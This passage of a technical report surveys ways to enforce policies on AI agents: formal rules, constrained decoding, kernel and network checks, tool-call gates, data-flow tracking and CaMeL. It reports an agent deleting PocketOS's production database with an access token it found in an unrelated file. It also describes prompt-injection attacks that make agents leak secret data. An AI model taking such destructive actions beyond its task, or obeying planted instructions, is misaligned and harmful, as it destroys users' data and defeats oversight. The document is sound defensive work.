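Ray shows that for some kinds of counting rule, no software can answer this question in every case. Two counters are enough to make it impossible if they can go down as well as up and the rule can test whether they are at zero. Such a rule can imitate any computer program, and it can be written to block something exactly when that program eventually stops. No software can decide for every program whether it will stop. A gate can still enforce such a rule, because it only has to update the counters after each action, not predict what the rule will do over all possible traces.

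The refund cap belongs to a class of rules that software can always analyse. In this class, counters only go up, each test compares one counter with a fixed number, and an action on one customer's account involves only that customer's counters. Two simplifications make the analysis possible. Once a counter has passed €1,000, its exact value no longer matters, so the software can treat all higher values as one. In whole euros, that leaves 1,002 cases. Customers also don't affect one another, so if any customer's cap can be broken, it can be broken in a trace with only one customer, and the software needs to examine one customer instead of millions.

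Ray proves that the memory needed for the analysis grows moderately with the size of the rules, although the analysis may take a long time. The class also includes limits on requests per hour, rules that require a login before access, and bans on sending anything after a user withdraws permission.

Small changes in wording can take a rule out of the class. "A customer's refunds may never exceed their purchases" compares two running totals, and Ray notes that such comparisons bring the impossibility back even if both totals only go up. A tool may still handle this rule, but no tool can handle every rule of that form. A fixed cap is the better choice where it would do nearly as well.

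### Turning written instructions into rules

Organisations have many written instructions, and turning them into formal rules by hand is slow. A language model can translate them faster, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) observes that existing systems usually rely on a single model call and don't validate the result. The paper proposes that a translation is correct only if the text and the formal rules agree on what is allowed in every situation the system can reach.

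*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, June 2026) describes a more careful process. A model reads the agent's instructions, the descriptions of its tools and the organisation's policy documents, then drafts rules in Cedar, a language Amazon developed for writing access rules. Ordinary software checks the draft for syntax errors, references to things that don't exist, contradictions and rules that have no effect. A second model checks whether the rules match the meaning of the text. Any problems found by either check go back to the first model, which redrafts the rules.

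Mondl and colleagues tested the process on MedAgentBench, a set of tasks for agents that work with electronic medical records. The written policy came from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026), which sets out 88 rules for such an agent and implements 23 of them in hand-written code. Mondl and colleagues generated Cedar rules from the same policy, added some that a model had copied from the earlier paper's code, and replayed recorded agent runs to see which the rules would have blocked.

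The rules blocked all 99 adversarial runs in which the agent tried to write to a medical record, but they also blocked 253 of the 259 runs in which it tried to on ordinary tasks. Mondl and colleagues count a high block rate as a success, since it shows that their rules cover more of the policy than the 23 handwritten ones. They didn't measure whether an agent could still do its job.

The figures are also hard to interpret because a recording can't respond to a block. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, required the user's confirmation before any write. A live agent might have asked for confirmation when blocked and then carried on. So the replay doesn't prove that the rules would make the agent useless, but it also gives no reason to think that they allow the right things.

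The published rules show more clearly what goes wrong when a policy is translated into formal rules. The policy required the agent to retrieve only the information it needed, and the formal rule forbids any request for more than 50 entries. This blocks a request for 60 test results that a doctor needs, but allows ten unnecessary requests for 50 entries each. Another instruction allowed access to records only for patient care. The corresponding rule checks that the "purpose" field of a request, if there is one, contains the words "patient care". The agent fills in that field itself, so enforcement depends on the agent's honesty.

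Two rules about urgent orders are worse together than either is alone. The policy said that an order should be marked urgent only if the user had asked for urgency, so one rule blocks the priority "stat", the medical term for "immediately", unless the user asked for it. The other rule, copied from the earlier program code, blocks every priority except "stat". Together, they block any order marked as routine and allow only orders marked "stat" at the user's request and orders that state no priority.

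Mondl and colleagues found in field tests that people tended to write overly strict rules for high-stakes work. They acknowledge that rules that are too narrow can hamper an agent so much that developers switch the protection off, and they rely on the second model to detect impractical rules.

Cedar also stores nothing between requests, so it evaluates each one separately. The surrounding software has to keep the trace and supply facts such as "the user has confirmed". For the refund cap, that software would have to maintain the counter, and an error there would break the cap even if the Cedar rule were correct.

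A simple precaution is to let the translator report failure. *VIGIL* (2026), a system that enforces written rules for agents' skills, instructs its translating model to answer "Unsupported" when it cannot connect a rule to existing actions and data. A person then knows that no rule enforces the instruction, which is more useful than a rule with an arbitrary limit of 50.

### Finding contradictory and empty rule sets

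Contradictions between prohibitions are easy to miss because an agent that does nothing obeys all of them. Adding a prohibition never creates a logical conflict. It only shrinks the set of permitted actions, possibly until nothing useful is left. A search for contradictions might miss the fault in the two rules on urgent orders, since some orders still get through. To find that fault, someone has to state what the agent must remain able to do.

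*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) builds its method around such statements. Before any model writes the final rules, a reviewer approves small pieces of the requirements one at a time. The system combines these into floors, the requests the rules must allow, and ceilings, the most the rules may allow. A model then writes the rules, and a program checks that they lie between the two for every possible request. If they don't, the program returns a request that the rules wrongly allow or deny and indicates whether the model should tighten or loosen them. A floor that included routine medical orders would have exposed the faulty pair.

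In a test with 200 written requirements, the finished rules permitted exactly the same requests as a reference version in 178 cases, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the rules directly. Three of the other 22 runs never finished. The remaining 19 produced rules that passed every check but were incorrect because the floors or ceilings were wrong. In most of these 19 cases, a floor required access that the reference version denied.

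The method therefore moves the risk of mistakes from the rules to the statement of what people want, where a reviewer is more likely to notice them. But models did most of the reviewing in these tests, so it is unclear how well busy engineers would do. For limits on how often something may happen, the system checks only that the rule names a counter and a threshold, so it would not detect a refund counter that added up the wrong thing.

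Some checks are easy enough to run on any set of rules. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* recommends confirming that every written requirement has at least one formal rule, because a condition missing from the rules cannot be enforced. Its tools also check for contradictions, redundant rules and surprising circumstances in which an action would be allowed. Vatsa and colleagues test that each condition allows some requests but not all, and that the conditions for any one permission can hold at the same time. If a refund required an account to be both active and closed, nobody could receive one. Their system finds the smallest group of conditions that conflict, so the reviewer knows which ones to reconsider.

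These checks would still miss some simple mistakes. Suppose the payment system records refunds in cents and the programmer writes the cap as 1,000. The rule then blocks everything above €10 a day, but it is neither empty nor contradictory, because it allows some refunds and blocks others. If the payment system uses euros and the programmer writes the cap as 100,000, thinking in cents, the rule passes the same checks and allows €100,000 a day. The worked example catches both errors. The gate must allow a first refund of €400, but the €10 cap would block it. After refunds of €400 and €350, the gate must refuse another €300, but the €100,000 cap would allow it.

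## Placing the check where every action must pass it

A check enforces a rule only if every route to the action passes through it. An agent's action usually goes through five stages, and engineers can put a check at any of them. The model writes text, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The harness reads the text as a tool call and runs the tool. The operating system starts programs and opens files on the tool's behalf. A request then crosses the network. Finally, a database, bank or cloud service allows or refuses the action based on the credentials sent with the request.

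| Place of the check | What the checker can observe | What it misses | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token generation | Each token before it joins the output | What a well-formed command does when it runs | Whoever runs the model |
| Tool-call boundary | The tool, its arguments and earlier calls | What scripts and programs do once a tool has started them | The harness's developer, and the agent too if it can edit the settings |
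| Operating system | Programs, files and connections on the machine | The meaning of text; effects inside outside services | The machine's administrator |
| Network | The destination of each request, and its contents if a proxy decrypts them | Anything that happens on the machine itself | The network's administrator |
| The resource's own permissions | Every request to the resource, by any route | The agent's task and what it did elsewhere | The account's owner, within what the provider offers |

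A check at the resource is harder to bypass than one near the model, but it has less information about what the agent is trying to do and often has to evaluate a single request with no context.

### Constraining the text a model can write

A language model gives every possible next token a probability, and the software that runs the model picks one accordingly. Constrained generation changes how the software picks:

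1. The model computes a probability *p(v)* for each possible next token *v*.
2. A parser, which tracks how the text so far fits a formal grammar, finds the set *A* of tokens after which the text could still become valid output.
3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1.
4. It picks a token from *A*, adds it to the text and starts again. The token that ends the output belongs to *A* only when the text is complete and valid.

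The new probability of a token *v* is therefore

*q(v)* = *p(v)* / Σ *p(w)* if *v* ∈ *A*, and 0 otherwise,

where the sum runs over all tokens *w* in *A*. Suppose a database tool accepts the commands "read" and "add", and the model gives "delete" a probability of 70%, "read" 20% and "add" 10%. After the rescaling, "read" has 67% and "add" 33%. No prompt can make the model write "delete" in that position.

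Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that every finished output fits the grammar, because each step leaves text that can still be completed to fit it and the output can end only when it is complete. The proof doesn't cover unfinished text, so the harness should discard any output that a length limit cuts off.

In the example, the model gave a deletion the highest probability but had to do something else. A grammar should therefore include a way to do nothing, or the model will have to choose an action to which it gave a low probability.

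The rescaling can also distort the relative probabilities of valid outputs. Alpay and Senturk give an example with only two valid outputs, *a* and *ba*. Without constraints, the model writes *a* 6% of the time, *ba* 0.4% of the time, and something invalid otherwise. This makes *a* 15 times as likely as *ba*, but under the constraint the model writes *a* 60% of the time and *ba* 40%. The model starts with *b* 40% of the time, and the parser allows it because a valid ending exists, however improbable. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) warns that constraints can degrade the output in this way.

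Even so, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, found that constrained models were at least as accurate as unconstrained ones given the same prompt and required format. They trace most of the losses in earlier studies to differences in prompts. The two results are compatible. In the example, *ba* becomes a hundred times more likely and *a* only ten times, but both valid outputs become more likely, so the correct one does too, whichever it is.

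Constrained generation guarantees the form of an output but does not ensure that the content is sensible. Li (2026), in *When JSON Is Not Enough*, tested four models as restaurant ordering agents on 300 orders. With the constraint on, every response had the required form. The best model got 81.3% of the orders exactly right and accepted none that it should have refused. The weakest got 2.0% right and wrongly accepted an order in 41.7% of cases. When a customer asked for no dairy but wanted cheese sauce on the fries, one model returned a well-formed order for fries with cheese sauce. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), constraining models that already wrote well-formed tool calls changed the share of correct calls by 0.0 percentage points.

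A grammar can restrict some content if the software builds the grammar from current facts. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decode-Time Grammars*, do this while the model is writing, so that a command to switch branches in a software project can name only branches that exist. When the model could write any name, all 90 queries in one set of difficult database tasks named a column that didn't exist. Their method makes this error impossible. A grammar could likewise limit a support agent's refund call to the customer whose request is open. The refund cap of €1,000 a day is harder to enforce because it depends on a changing total. Zhang and colleagues say their grammar can't enforce rules about changing values without a separate monitor.

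### Checking below the tool call

A gate in the harness can keep such a total and compare each tool call with earlier ones, but it cannot observe what a tool does after it starts. An agent may write a script in one call and run it in the next, and the second call may contain only the script's name. If the script deletes a folder, a gate that looks for deletion commands in tool calls will miss the deletion.

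Every program must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or connect to the network. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts the check in the Linux kernel. The check covers everything the agent starts, including scripts started by other scripts.

ActPlane's rules can refer to earlier events. One rule, based on a real project's instructions, stops the agent from committing code (recording a new version) unless the tests have passed since the last change. For rules about data, ActPlane labels any program that reads a sensitive file, such as a file of passwords, and the label spreads to any file the program writes and any program it starts. A rule can then keep labelled programs off the network, which enforces a ban on sending after reading even if one program reads the file and another sends the data.

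ActPlane lets agents write many of the rules themselves. Zheng and colleagues studied the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and found that only 26.4% of the rules whose effects a system could observe named all the files and commands they applied to. For the others, somebody had to work out details such as what "the full test suite" meant in that project. The agent is well placed to do this because it is already reading the project's files.

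An agent that writes rules might also weaken them, so ActPlane separates the rules by authority. A privileged process loads the enforcement engine and the most authoritative rules before the agent starts, and the agent can't write to either. Each group of programs then belongs to a domain, which inherits every rule of its parent domain and can only add more:

*rules(D)* = *rules(parent of D)* ∪ *rules added in D*.

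An agent can therefore tighten its own limits or those of a sub-agent, but never loosen the ones it inherited. The kernel also rejects indirect attempts to loosen them. For example, if an inherited rule has an exception for programs with a certain label, the agent can't add a rule that gives programs that label. Zheng and colleagues claim this protection only for rules loaded before the agent starts. A rule that an agent writes for itself helps it avoid honest mistakes, but an attacker who controls the agent can leave the rule out.

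A rule can have one of three effects. "Block" refuses an operation before it happens, "kill" ends the program just after it, and "notify" only sends the agent a message. When a model translated 607 project rules for ActPlane, 66% of the resulting clauses used "notify", so most of them were still advisory.

In 114 of the main test's 190 recorded sessions, the agent broke a rule openly, through a script, or through a harmless-looking file. ActPlane detected 77.2% of these violations. Three systems that worked at the level of prompts or tool calls detected 34% to 40%, and almost none of those hidden in files. Zheng and colleagues also counted the sessions in which the agent corrected a violation or completed permitted work undisturbed. This happened in 75.8% of sessions with ActPlane, compared with 45.3% to 48.9% with the other three systems.

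ActPlane missed some violations because the model had translated the rules too narrowly. After the model revised them, detection rose to 94.7%, but the model had seen the missed cases before the retest. Other rules were too broad, and ActPlane wrongly interfered in 18 of the 76 sessions that broke no rule.

A second test used 361 office and personal-assistant tasks. Without ActPlane, the agent did something unsafe in 106 of them. ActPlane prevented 78 of these cases (74%), but it also intervened in 16% of the tasks that the agent had completed safely without it. Some of the 28 cases it missed consisted of harmful text, which a check on files and programs can't recognise. In others, the agent changed data inside a separate service that ActPlane didn't monitor.

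ActPlane slows work only slightly. With 32 rules, replayed agent sessions took 1.9% longer, and compiling the Linux kernel, which constantly opens files and starts programs, took 6.5% longer. With 100 rules, the slowdown was at most 8.4%.

### Controlling where requests can go

A network check that programs can't bypass applies to every program behind it, including those nobody thought to name in a rule. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Managed Agents* describes an agent that runs in a container, an isolated part of a machine. All the agent's outgoing traffic has to pass through a proxy outside the container, which decrypts and inspects each request.

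A list of approved destinations can still let data reach the wrong account, because one address can serve thousands of customers. wal.sh's *How We Contain Claude*, a set of research notes on an Anthropic engineering post, describes a case in which Claude uploaded files to somebody else's account at an approved address. The proxy had checked only the destination, so Anthropic changed it to check the credential too and allow only the one issued to that agent's own session.

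### The PocketOS deletion

In the best-known agent accident of 2026, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS using a credential that allowed too much. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations and customers. The AI Incident Database dates the deletion to 24 April 2026. The founder, Crane, gives the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

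Cursor, a coding tool, was running Claude Opus 4.6 on a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, which is kept separate for testing. The agent found a mismatched credential and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single command. The deletion took nine seconds and also removed the volume's backups. The next day, people arrived to collect cars from PocketOS's customers, who had no record of who they were.

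The agent had instructions not to guess and not to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. Taken literally, the second instruction didn't cover deleting storage, because git is a tool for managing versions of code. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. A model's explanation after the fact is weak evidence of why it acted, but whatever the reason, the deletion succeeded because the token allowed it and no other check blocked it.

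Crane had created the token to add and remove web addresses for the company's services, and didn't realise that it could do anything else. He wrote that Railway's tokens couldn't be limited by operation, environment or resource. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that this was an account token, the broadest kind, and that narrower ones existed. He conceded that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. Railway's documentation, *Public API*, confirms that a project token works in only one environment.

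However, Crane was right about operations. The documentation lists no way to limit these tokens to certain operations. In *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, a user called dimau later asked for a read-only token, and the accepted answer was that Railway had none.

| Token the agent might have found | Could it delete the production volume? |
|---|---|
| Account token (the actual one) | Yes |
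| Project token for staging | No |
| Project token for production | Probably, since Railway lists no limit by operation |
| Token for managing web addresses only | No, but Railway didn't offer one |

The agent's task required only a staging token, which would have prevented the loss. But a staging token may not have been enough for Crane's original purpose. If the web addresses belonged to the live service, managing them required access to production, and even the narrowest token available could probably have deleted the database. In that case, the safe choice was to keep the token off any machine where an agent worked.

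Checks elsewhere would have had trouble blocking this command. Railway uses one internet address for staging and production, so a list of approved destinations couldn't have allowed one and blocked the other. A check in the kernel would have detected only an ordinary program opening an encrypted connection. A gate in the harness could have searched the command for the name of the delete operation, but would have missed the same request inside a script. Only Railway's servers received every deletion request and had a record of which volume was in production.

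Railway's safeguard gave customers 48 hours to undo a volume deletion made on the website, but deletions through the programming interface were immediate. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. A Railway employee explained in the support forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window didn't apply to the programming interface. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the window to the programming interface, as it announced in *Undoable volume deletes* (2026). It also recovered PocketOS's data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

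### Leaving no way around the check

Railway's mistake suggests a first design rule, which is to enforce each limit at the narrowest point that all routes to the action share. To find that point, engineers can draw every route from the agent to the action, including those that use scripts, saved passwords or other services that could act for the agent. A check covers the action if removing the check's point from the drawing would leave no route to the action.

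Several points may pass this test, and the best is one where the checker also has the facts it needs to apply the rule. A ban on deleting customer records belongs in the database's own permissions. But the database has no record of whether the agent has read a confidential file, so a ban on sending messages after reading one belongs in the kernel or the harness. If no single point covers every route, it is usually safer to close some routes than to copy the check onto every route, because one could be missed.

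An agent should also have only the access its task requires. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* divides an agent's risk into the chance of a failure and the damage it could do. Training and safeguards have reduced the chance, but the possible damage grows with every permission the agent receives.

Agents often receive too much access because they act under a person's account and inherit all of that person's rights. *Restricted Session Scope for agents (General availability)* (2026), from the data-hosting company Snowflake, describes how an administrator can limit this access by setting a ceiling that applies only while an agent is active. The agent can take an action only if both the user's rights and the ceiling allow it. An analyst who is allowed to delete tables can therefore use an agent that can only read them.

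The checker needs its own user account. If it shares the agent's account, the agent can usually stop it or read its passwords. With a separate account, the checker can hold the only credential for the payment service, so the agent has to request every refund through the checker.

The agent must also be unable to change the checker's settings or the evidence that a rule relies on. For example, ActPlane's kernel check can confirm that the tests passed before a commit, but an agent that can edit the tests can make them pass.

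Finally, what runs must be exactly what the checker approved. Suppose a gate reads a script, approves it and then runs whatever file has that name. If the file changes in between, the gate runs a script it never approved. The gate can avoid this by keeping its own copy and running that. In ActPlane, "block" leaves no gap between the check and the operation because the kernel decides as part of the operation itself. "Kill" acts only after the operation, so it can't save the first file a program deletes, though it can stop the program from deleting a second.

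## Building a gate for agents that call software tools

In the harness, a gate receives each of the agent's proposals as a tool name with labelled arguments. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define such a gate as a function

*g*(tool name, arguments, current state) → allow or reject.

The function changes no records and calls no model, so the same proposal in the same state always gets the same verdict. If several gates apply, the harness runs them in order and stops at the first rejection. The tool then doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason for the rejection instead of the tool's result.

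### One cancellation, step by step

Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent serves a customer played by another language model. The airline's cancellation tool checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it. The policy on who may cancel appears only in the agent's instructions, so it is an advisory limit.

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, which uses the same benchmark, turns the policy into exact rules. Nobody may cancel a trip after flying part of it. Otherwise, a customer may cancel if at least one of these conditions holds:

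- the customer booked within the last 24 hours;
- the airline has cancelled the flight;
- the ticket is in business class;
- the customer has travel insurance and gives a reason it covers, which means health or weather.

Suppose that a customer bought an economy ticket three days ago without insurance, but tells the agent that they bought it this morning.

1. The agent believes the customer and proposes to cancel the reservation.
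2. The harness holds the call and passes it to the gate, which can read the airline's database.
3. The gate looks up the reservation and finds an unused economy ticket, 72 hours old and uninsured, for a flight that is still scheduled.
4. None of the four conditions holds, so the gate rejects the call and returns the reason.
5. The agent reads the reason and tells the customer that the airline can't cancel this ticket.

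The customer's story does not affect whether the gate allows a call. In one benchmark task, the customer tells a false story of this kind. Agents with gates solved the task in all 16 runs, while agents without them solved it at most once in 16 runs.

The insurance condition is weaker, because the database doesn't record why the customer wants to cancel. The rules in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* take the reason from the customer's messages, so an insured customer who falsely claims to be ill gets the cancellation. To prevent this, the airline would have to ask for a medical certificate first.

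Translating a policy into rules can also easily turn one of several alternatives into a requirement. In the same paper, a language model translated the airline policy into rules five times, and the researchers ran each version on three tasks. In seven of the eight failed runs, the rules wrongly blocked a cancellation, mainly because they required a covered reason from every customer, not only from those relying on insurance. The translation process had compared its rules with recorded decisions, but the recording contained only three attempted cancellations, all of them violations, so a rule that blocked every cancellation would have passed.

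### What the airline gates changed

Reddy and colleagues ran an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model, five times on each of the 50 airline tasks. Of the failures, 78% were silent wrong states, in which the final database was wrong but no tool had reported an error. Such a run would appear to have gone well to an operator reading its record.

They then added four gates and audited them by comparing each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. A block counted as correct if the solution also avoided that call.

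| Gate | What it blocks | Correct blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling an ineligible reservation | 161 of 161 (100%) |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers | 9 of 9 (100%) |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent hasn't read in this session | 70 of 90 (78%) |
| Baggage | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags against the policy | 2 of 42 (5%) |

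With the four gates, the agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. A replication with 15 new runs per task gave almost the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks the agent solved in all five runs rose even more, from 8% to 26%.

Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be chance.

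Nearly all of the gain came from the cancellation gate. Removing it from a larger set of five gates lowered the success rate, while removing any of the other four raised the rate slightly, even the passenger gate, which had made no wrong blocks. The baggage gate's blocks were usually wrong, and because a gate is deterministic, it will repeat the same mistake every time. The audit counts only blocks, so it can't show how many violations the gates let through.

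Gates helped much less where the tools already enforced their own rules. The benchmark's retail tools reject many forbidden calls with an error. On eight retail tasks, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 runs without gates and 37 of 64 with them, a difference that could be due to chance. A programming error in the gates explains most of the drop, because it blocked corrected second attempts that the tools would have accepted. A company that controls the tool can put the rule in the tool instead of building a gate.

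The authors describe their result for the stronger GPT-5.2 as only suggestive. Its success rate rose from 61.2% to 71.6%, but they didn't replicate the test, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* provides some supporting evidence. With a larger set of rules, the success rate on the airline tasks rose from 63.0% to 77.5% for GPT-5.2 and from 78.5% to 86.0% for Claude Opus 4.5, but fell from 82.5% to 81.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. On retail tasks, the average for the three models rose only from 86.3% to 87.4%.

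The airline result may not hold on other tasks, because Reddy and colleagues developed and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, and the replication changed the random seeds but not the tasks. Some of the gain may come from the rejection messages, which remind the agent of the policy. A more forceful prompt might have helped too, but not against a customer who lies about the booking date.

### Rules about the order of calls

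The read-before-write gate needs a record of what the agent did earlier in the session. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, built a system called Agent-C for rules of this kind. One of their examples is a shop whose agent must identify a customer before it looks at an order. The developer writes that a successful customer search must come before any request for order details, and that the customer it found must own the order. Agent-C translates this into a logical formula and applies it while the model is writing a tool call:

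1. It reads the name and arguments of the proposed call, and looks up facts such as who owns the order.
2. It adds the call to the trace and passes the result to Z3, a program that determines whether logical formulas can all be true together. The formulas are compatible if the trace can still be continued in a way that obeys the rule.
3. If they are compatible, the call runs. If not, Agent-C deletes the call from the model's output and the model tries again from that point.
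4. After a set number of failed attempts, Agent-C substitutes a harmless call that only records an error.

Deleting part of an output requires access to the model's token probabilities, which commercial providers don't fully expose. With their models, Agent-C has to request a whole new answer. The rule holds either way, but requesting a new answer uses more tokens. It also lowered the small model Qwen3-8B's completion rate on retail tasks from 42.1% to 36.5%.

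Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. With Agent-C, every model obeyed the formal rules in every run, including runs in which a simulated customer pressed for something forbidden. Without Agent-C, Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the forbidden request in 29% of the retail runs with such a customer.

| Model | Retail tasks completed, without → with Agent-C | Airline tasks completed, without → with Agent-C |
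|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 25.5% → 53.3% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.5% → 80.5% | 42.0% → 43.5% |
| GPT-5 | 71.0% → 73.6% | 38.0% → 42.8% |

These figures show no drop in completed tasks, but they count a task only if the agent also obeyed the policy. The total number finished, including those finished by breaking a rule, could still have fallen. The clearer drawback is speed, since Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds per ordinary task with Agent-C and 333 without it.

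The perfect compliance also depends on an accurate trace. Some rules require the customer's consent, and the researchers gave the agent a tool for recording it. An agent that used this tool without asking the customer would still pass the check. It would be safer for the harness to take consent directly from the customer's message.

Agent-C also accepts rules such as "after opening a file, close it", which no gate can enforce by blocking calls. For such rules, it guarantees only that any run that ends normally has met them. If the agent stops with the file still open, Agent-C marks the run as ending in an error.

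### Tracking where data came from

Some rules depend on where information came from, not just on the order of calls. An email to an outsider may be harmless if its text comes from a public report, but not if it comes from a secret file. FORGE, the system presented in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, records each message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the later events it may have influenced. Before an action runs, FORGE follows the arrows backwards to find everything the action could depend on.

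Developers write the rules in Datalog, a language of if-then statements that can refer to themselves. For example, an event counts as tainted if it is untrusted input or depends on a tainted event, which covers a chain of dependencies of any length. Another rule can then block any external email that depends on both untrusted input and secret data.

In one test, an agent based on GPT-4.1-mini had to summarise a document containing a planted instruction to email secret merger plans to an outsider. When the only safeguard was a prompt against leaking data, the agent sent the plans in all five runs. With FORGE, it sent them in none, and it still completed a harmless email task every time.

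The graph can cover several agents because a message between two agents is an event like any other. The researchers tested this on MALADE, a team of five agents that assesses the side effects of drugs. An agent needs a supervisor's approval to query the US Food and Drug Administration's database of drug labels, and the approval doesn't carry over to a later session. The agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs without FORGE and none with it. All 15 answers were correct in both conditions. FORGE increased the average run time from 59 to 67 seconds, mainly because blocked agents had to get approval and try again.

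A gate can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes by much more when the agent reads a lot of untrusted text. FORGE's developers measured this effect on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with attacks planted in the tools' results. In the comparison below, the GPT-4o agent also received a reminder of the user's request after each batch of results.

| Rules enforced by FORGE | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that took effect |
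|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% |
| No consequential action after reading untrusted text | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.3% |
| Each destination and target must have an authorised source | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.2% |

The strict policy blocks so much because a model's output may depend on anything the model has read, so a single untrusted email taints every later action. The finer policy checks individual arguments, so it allows the agent to email an address that the user typed, whatever else the agent has read.

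Even the finer policy needs special cases. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the request doesn't name the file, so FORGE identifies it from the folder listing and allows only that deletion. To stop the agent from then listing the folder again and deleting the next largest file, FORGE refuses a deletion if any earlier listing points to a different file.

The attacks that still worked under either policy got the agent to recommend a particular hotel in its answer. The gate didn't stop them because it checked only actions, and the recommendation needed no tool call.

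### Planning before reading untrusted text

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (Schneier on Security, 2025) contrasts it with the failed strategy of having AI models police themselves. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize some meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague.

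1. A planning model reads the request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the notes. It writes a short Python program that fetches the notes, has them summarised and sends the summary to the colleague.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and stores the notes in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. A separate, quarantined model reads the notes and writes the summary. It has no tools.
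4. The software labels each value with its source and permitted recipients, and checks these labels before every tool call.

An instruction hidden in the notes can't add a step to the program, but it can still corrupt the summary. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives an example in which data isn't labeled and an attacker's email gets the quarantined model to copy private notes into a reply. The plan already included sending the reply, so the notes leak. Labels on copied data would stop this but could miss a subtler leak. If the program sends one message when the notes mention a merger and another when they don't, the recipient learns about the merger even though no text was copied. CaMeL's strict mode also labels values according to the decisions behind them.

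The protection can fail when one CaMeL agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants and asked a team of three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a summary. The agent that read the database and the coordinating agent both kept to their plans, but the coordinator pasted the summary, which contained the planted instruction, into its request to the third agent. That agent's planning model treated the instruction as part of the user's request, so the agent also emailed the applicants' data to the attacker.

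To address this, the researchers send instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of cases without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent and 0.0% with separate channels. The tests used no rules about data labels, so the results measure only the benefit of fixing the plan in advance.

CaMeL can greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), an agent using it had the lowest attack success rate, 2.5%, but completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, a defence that filters the agent's input, attacks succeeded in 7.5% of cases and the agent completed 90% of tasks. One reason for such losses, according to *Twin Agent* (2026), is that a plan written before reading the data can't use the information in it. If a user asks an agent to do everything on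 a to-do list, the planner can't specify the actions without reading the list. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that the losses from their extended version tended to shrink as models became more capable, and were modest for the strongest.

The checks on data can further reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, built an agent that also plans before reading. It completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks without checks on data labels and 29.0% with them, while attack success fell to zero. Many legitimate tasks need untrusted data for an important action. For instance, an agent needs the account number on an invoice to pay a new supplier.

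A developer can usually start with simple gates that check only the current state, and add memory only for the rules that need it. CaMeL's separation makes most sense for an agent that reads text from strangers but does predictable work.

### Allowing by default or refusing by default

FORGE's rules can allow or deny an action, and a denial always overrides an allowance. If no rule applies, FORGE uses a default. Allowing by default suits an agent with many harmless tools and a few dangerous ones that the developer can list. Denying by default is better where an overlooked case could do lasting harm, because a missing rule then blocks useful work instead of permitting a violation.

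Rules can easily miss cases. A rule that denies emails to untrusted addresses doesn't apply to an email with a blank address field, which matters if the tool fills in an address by itself. FORGE needs another rule to deny such emails. A rule that allows only emails to trusted addresses would deny them without a second rule, but it must check every recipient. Otherwise, it would allow an email sent to both a trusted address and an attacker's address.

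An airline could let its agent look up timetables by default but refuse any change to a booking unless a rule allows it. An agent can still leak data with a read-only tool by requesting a web page whose address contains the data, so FORGE checks those requests too.

### Rejecting, replacing or escalating

Rejecting an action is the simplest response and usually the right one. Replacing an action works when there is only one safe version and it does what the user wanted. For example, FORGE can add a password to an approved web request so that the agent never has to hold it. But if a gate cut a €300 refund to €250 to stay under a cap, the customer would receive an amount that nobody had agreed to. A gate that replaces an action should at least report the change to the agent, or the agent may tell the customer that €300 is on its way.

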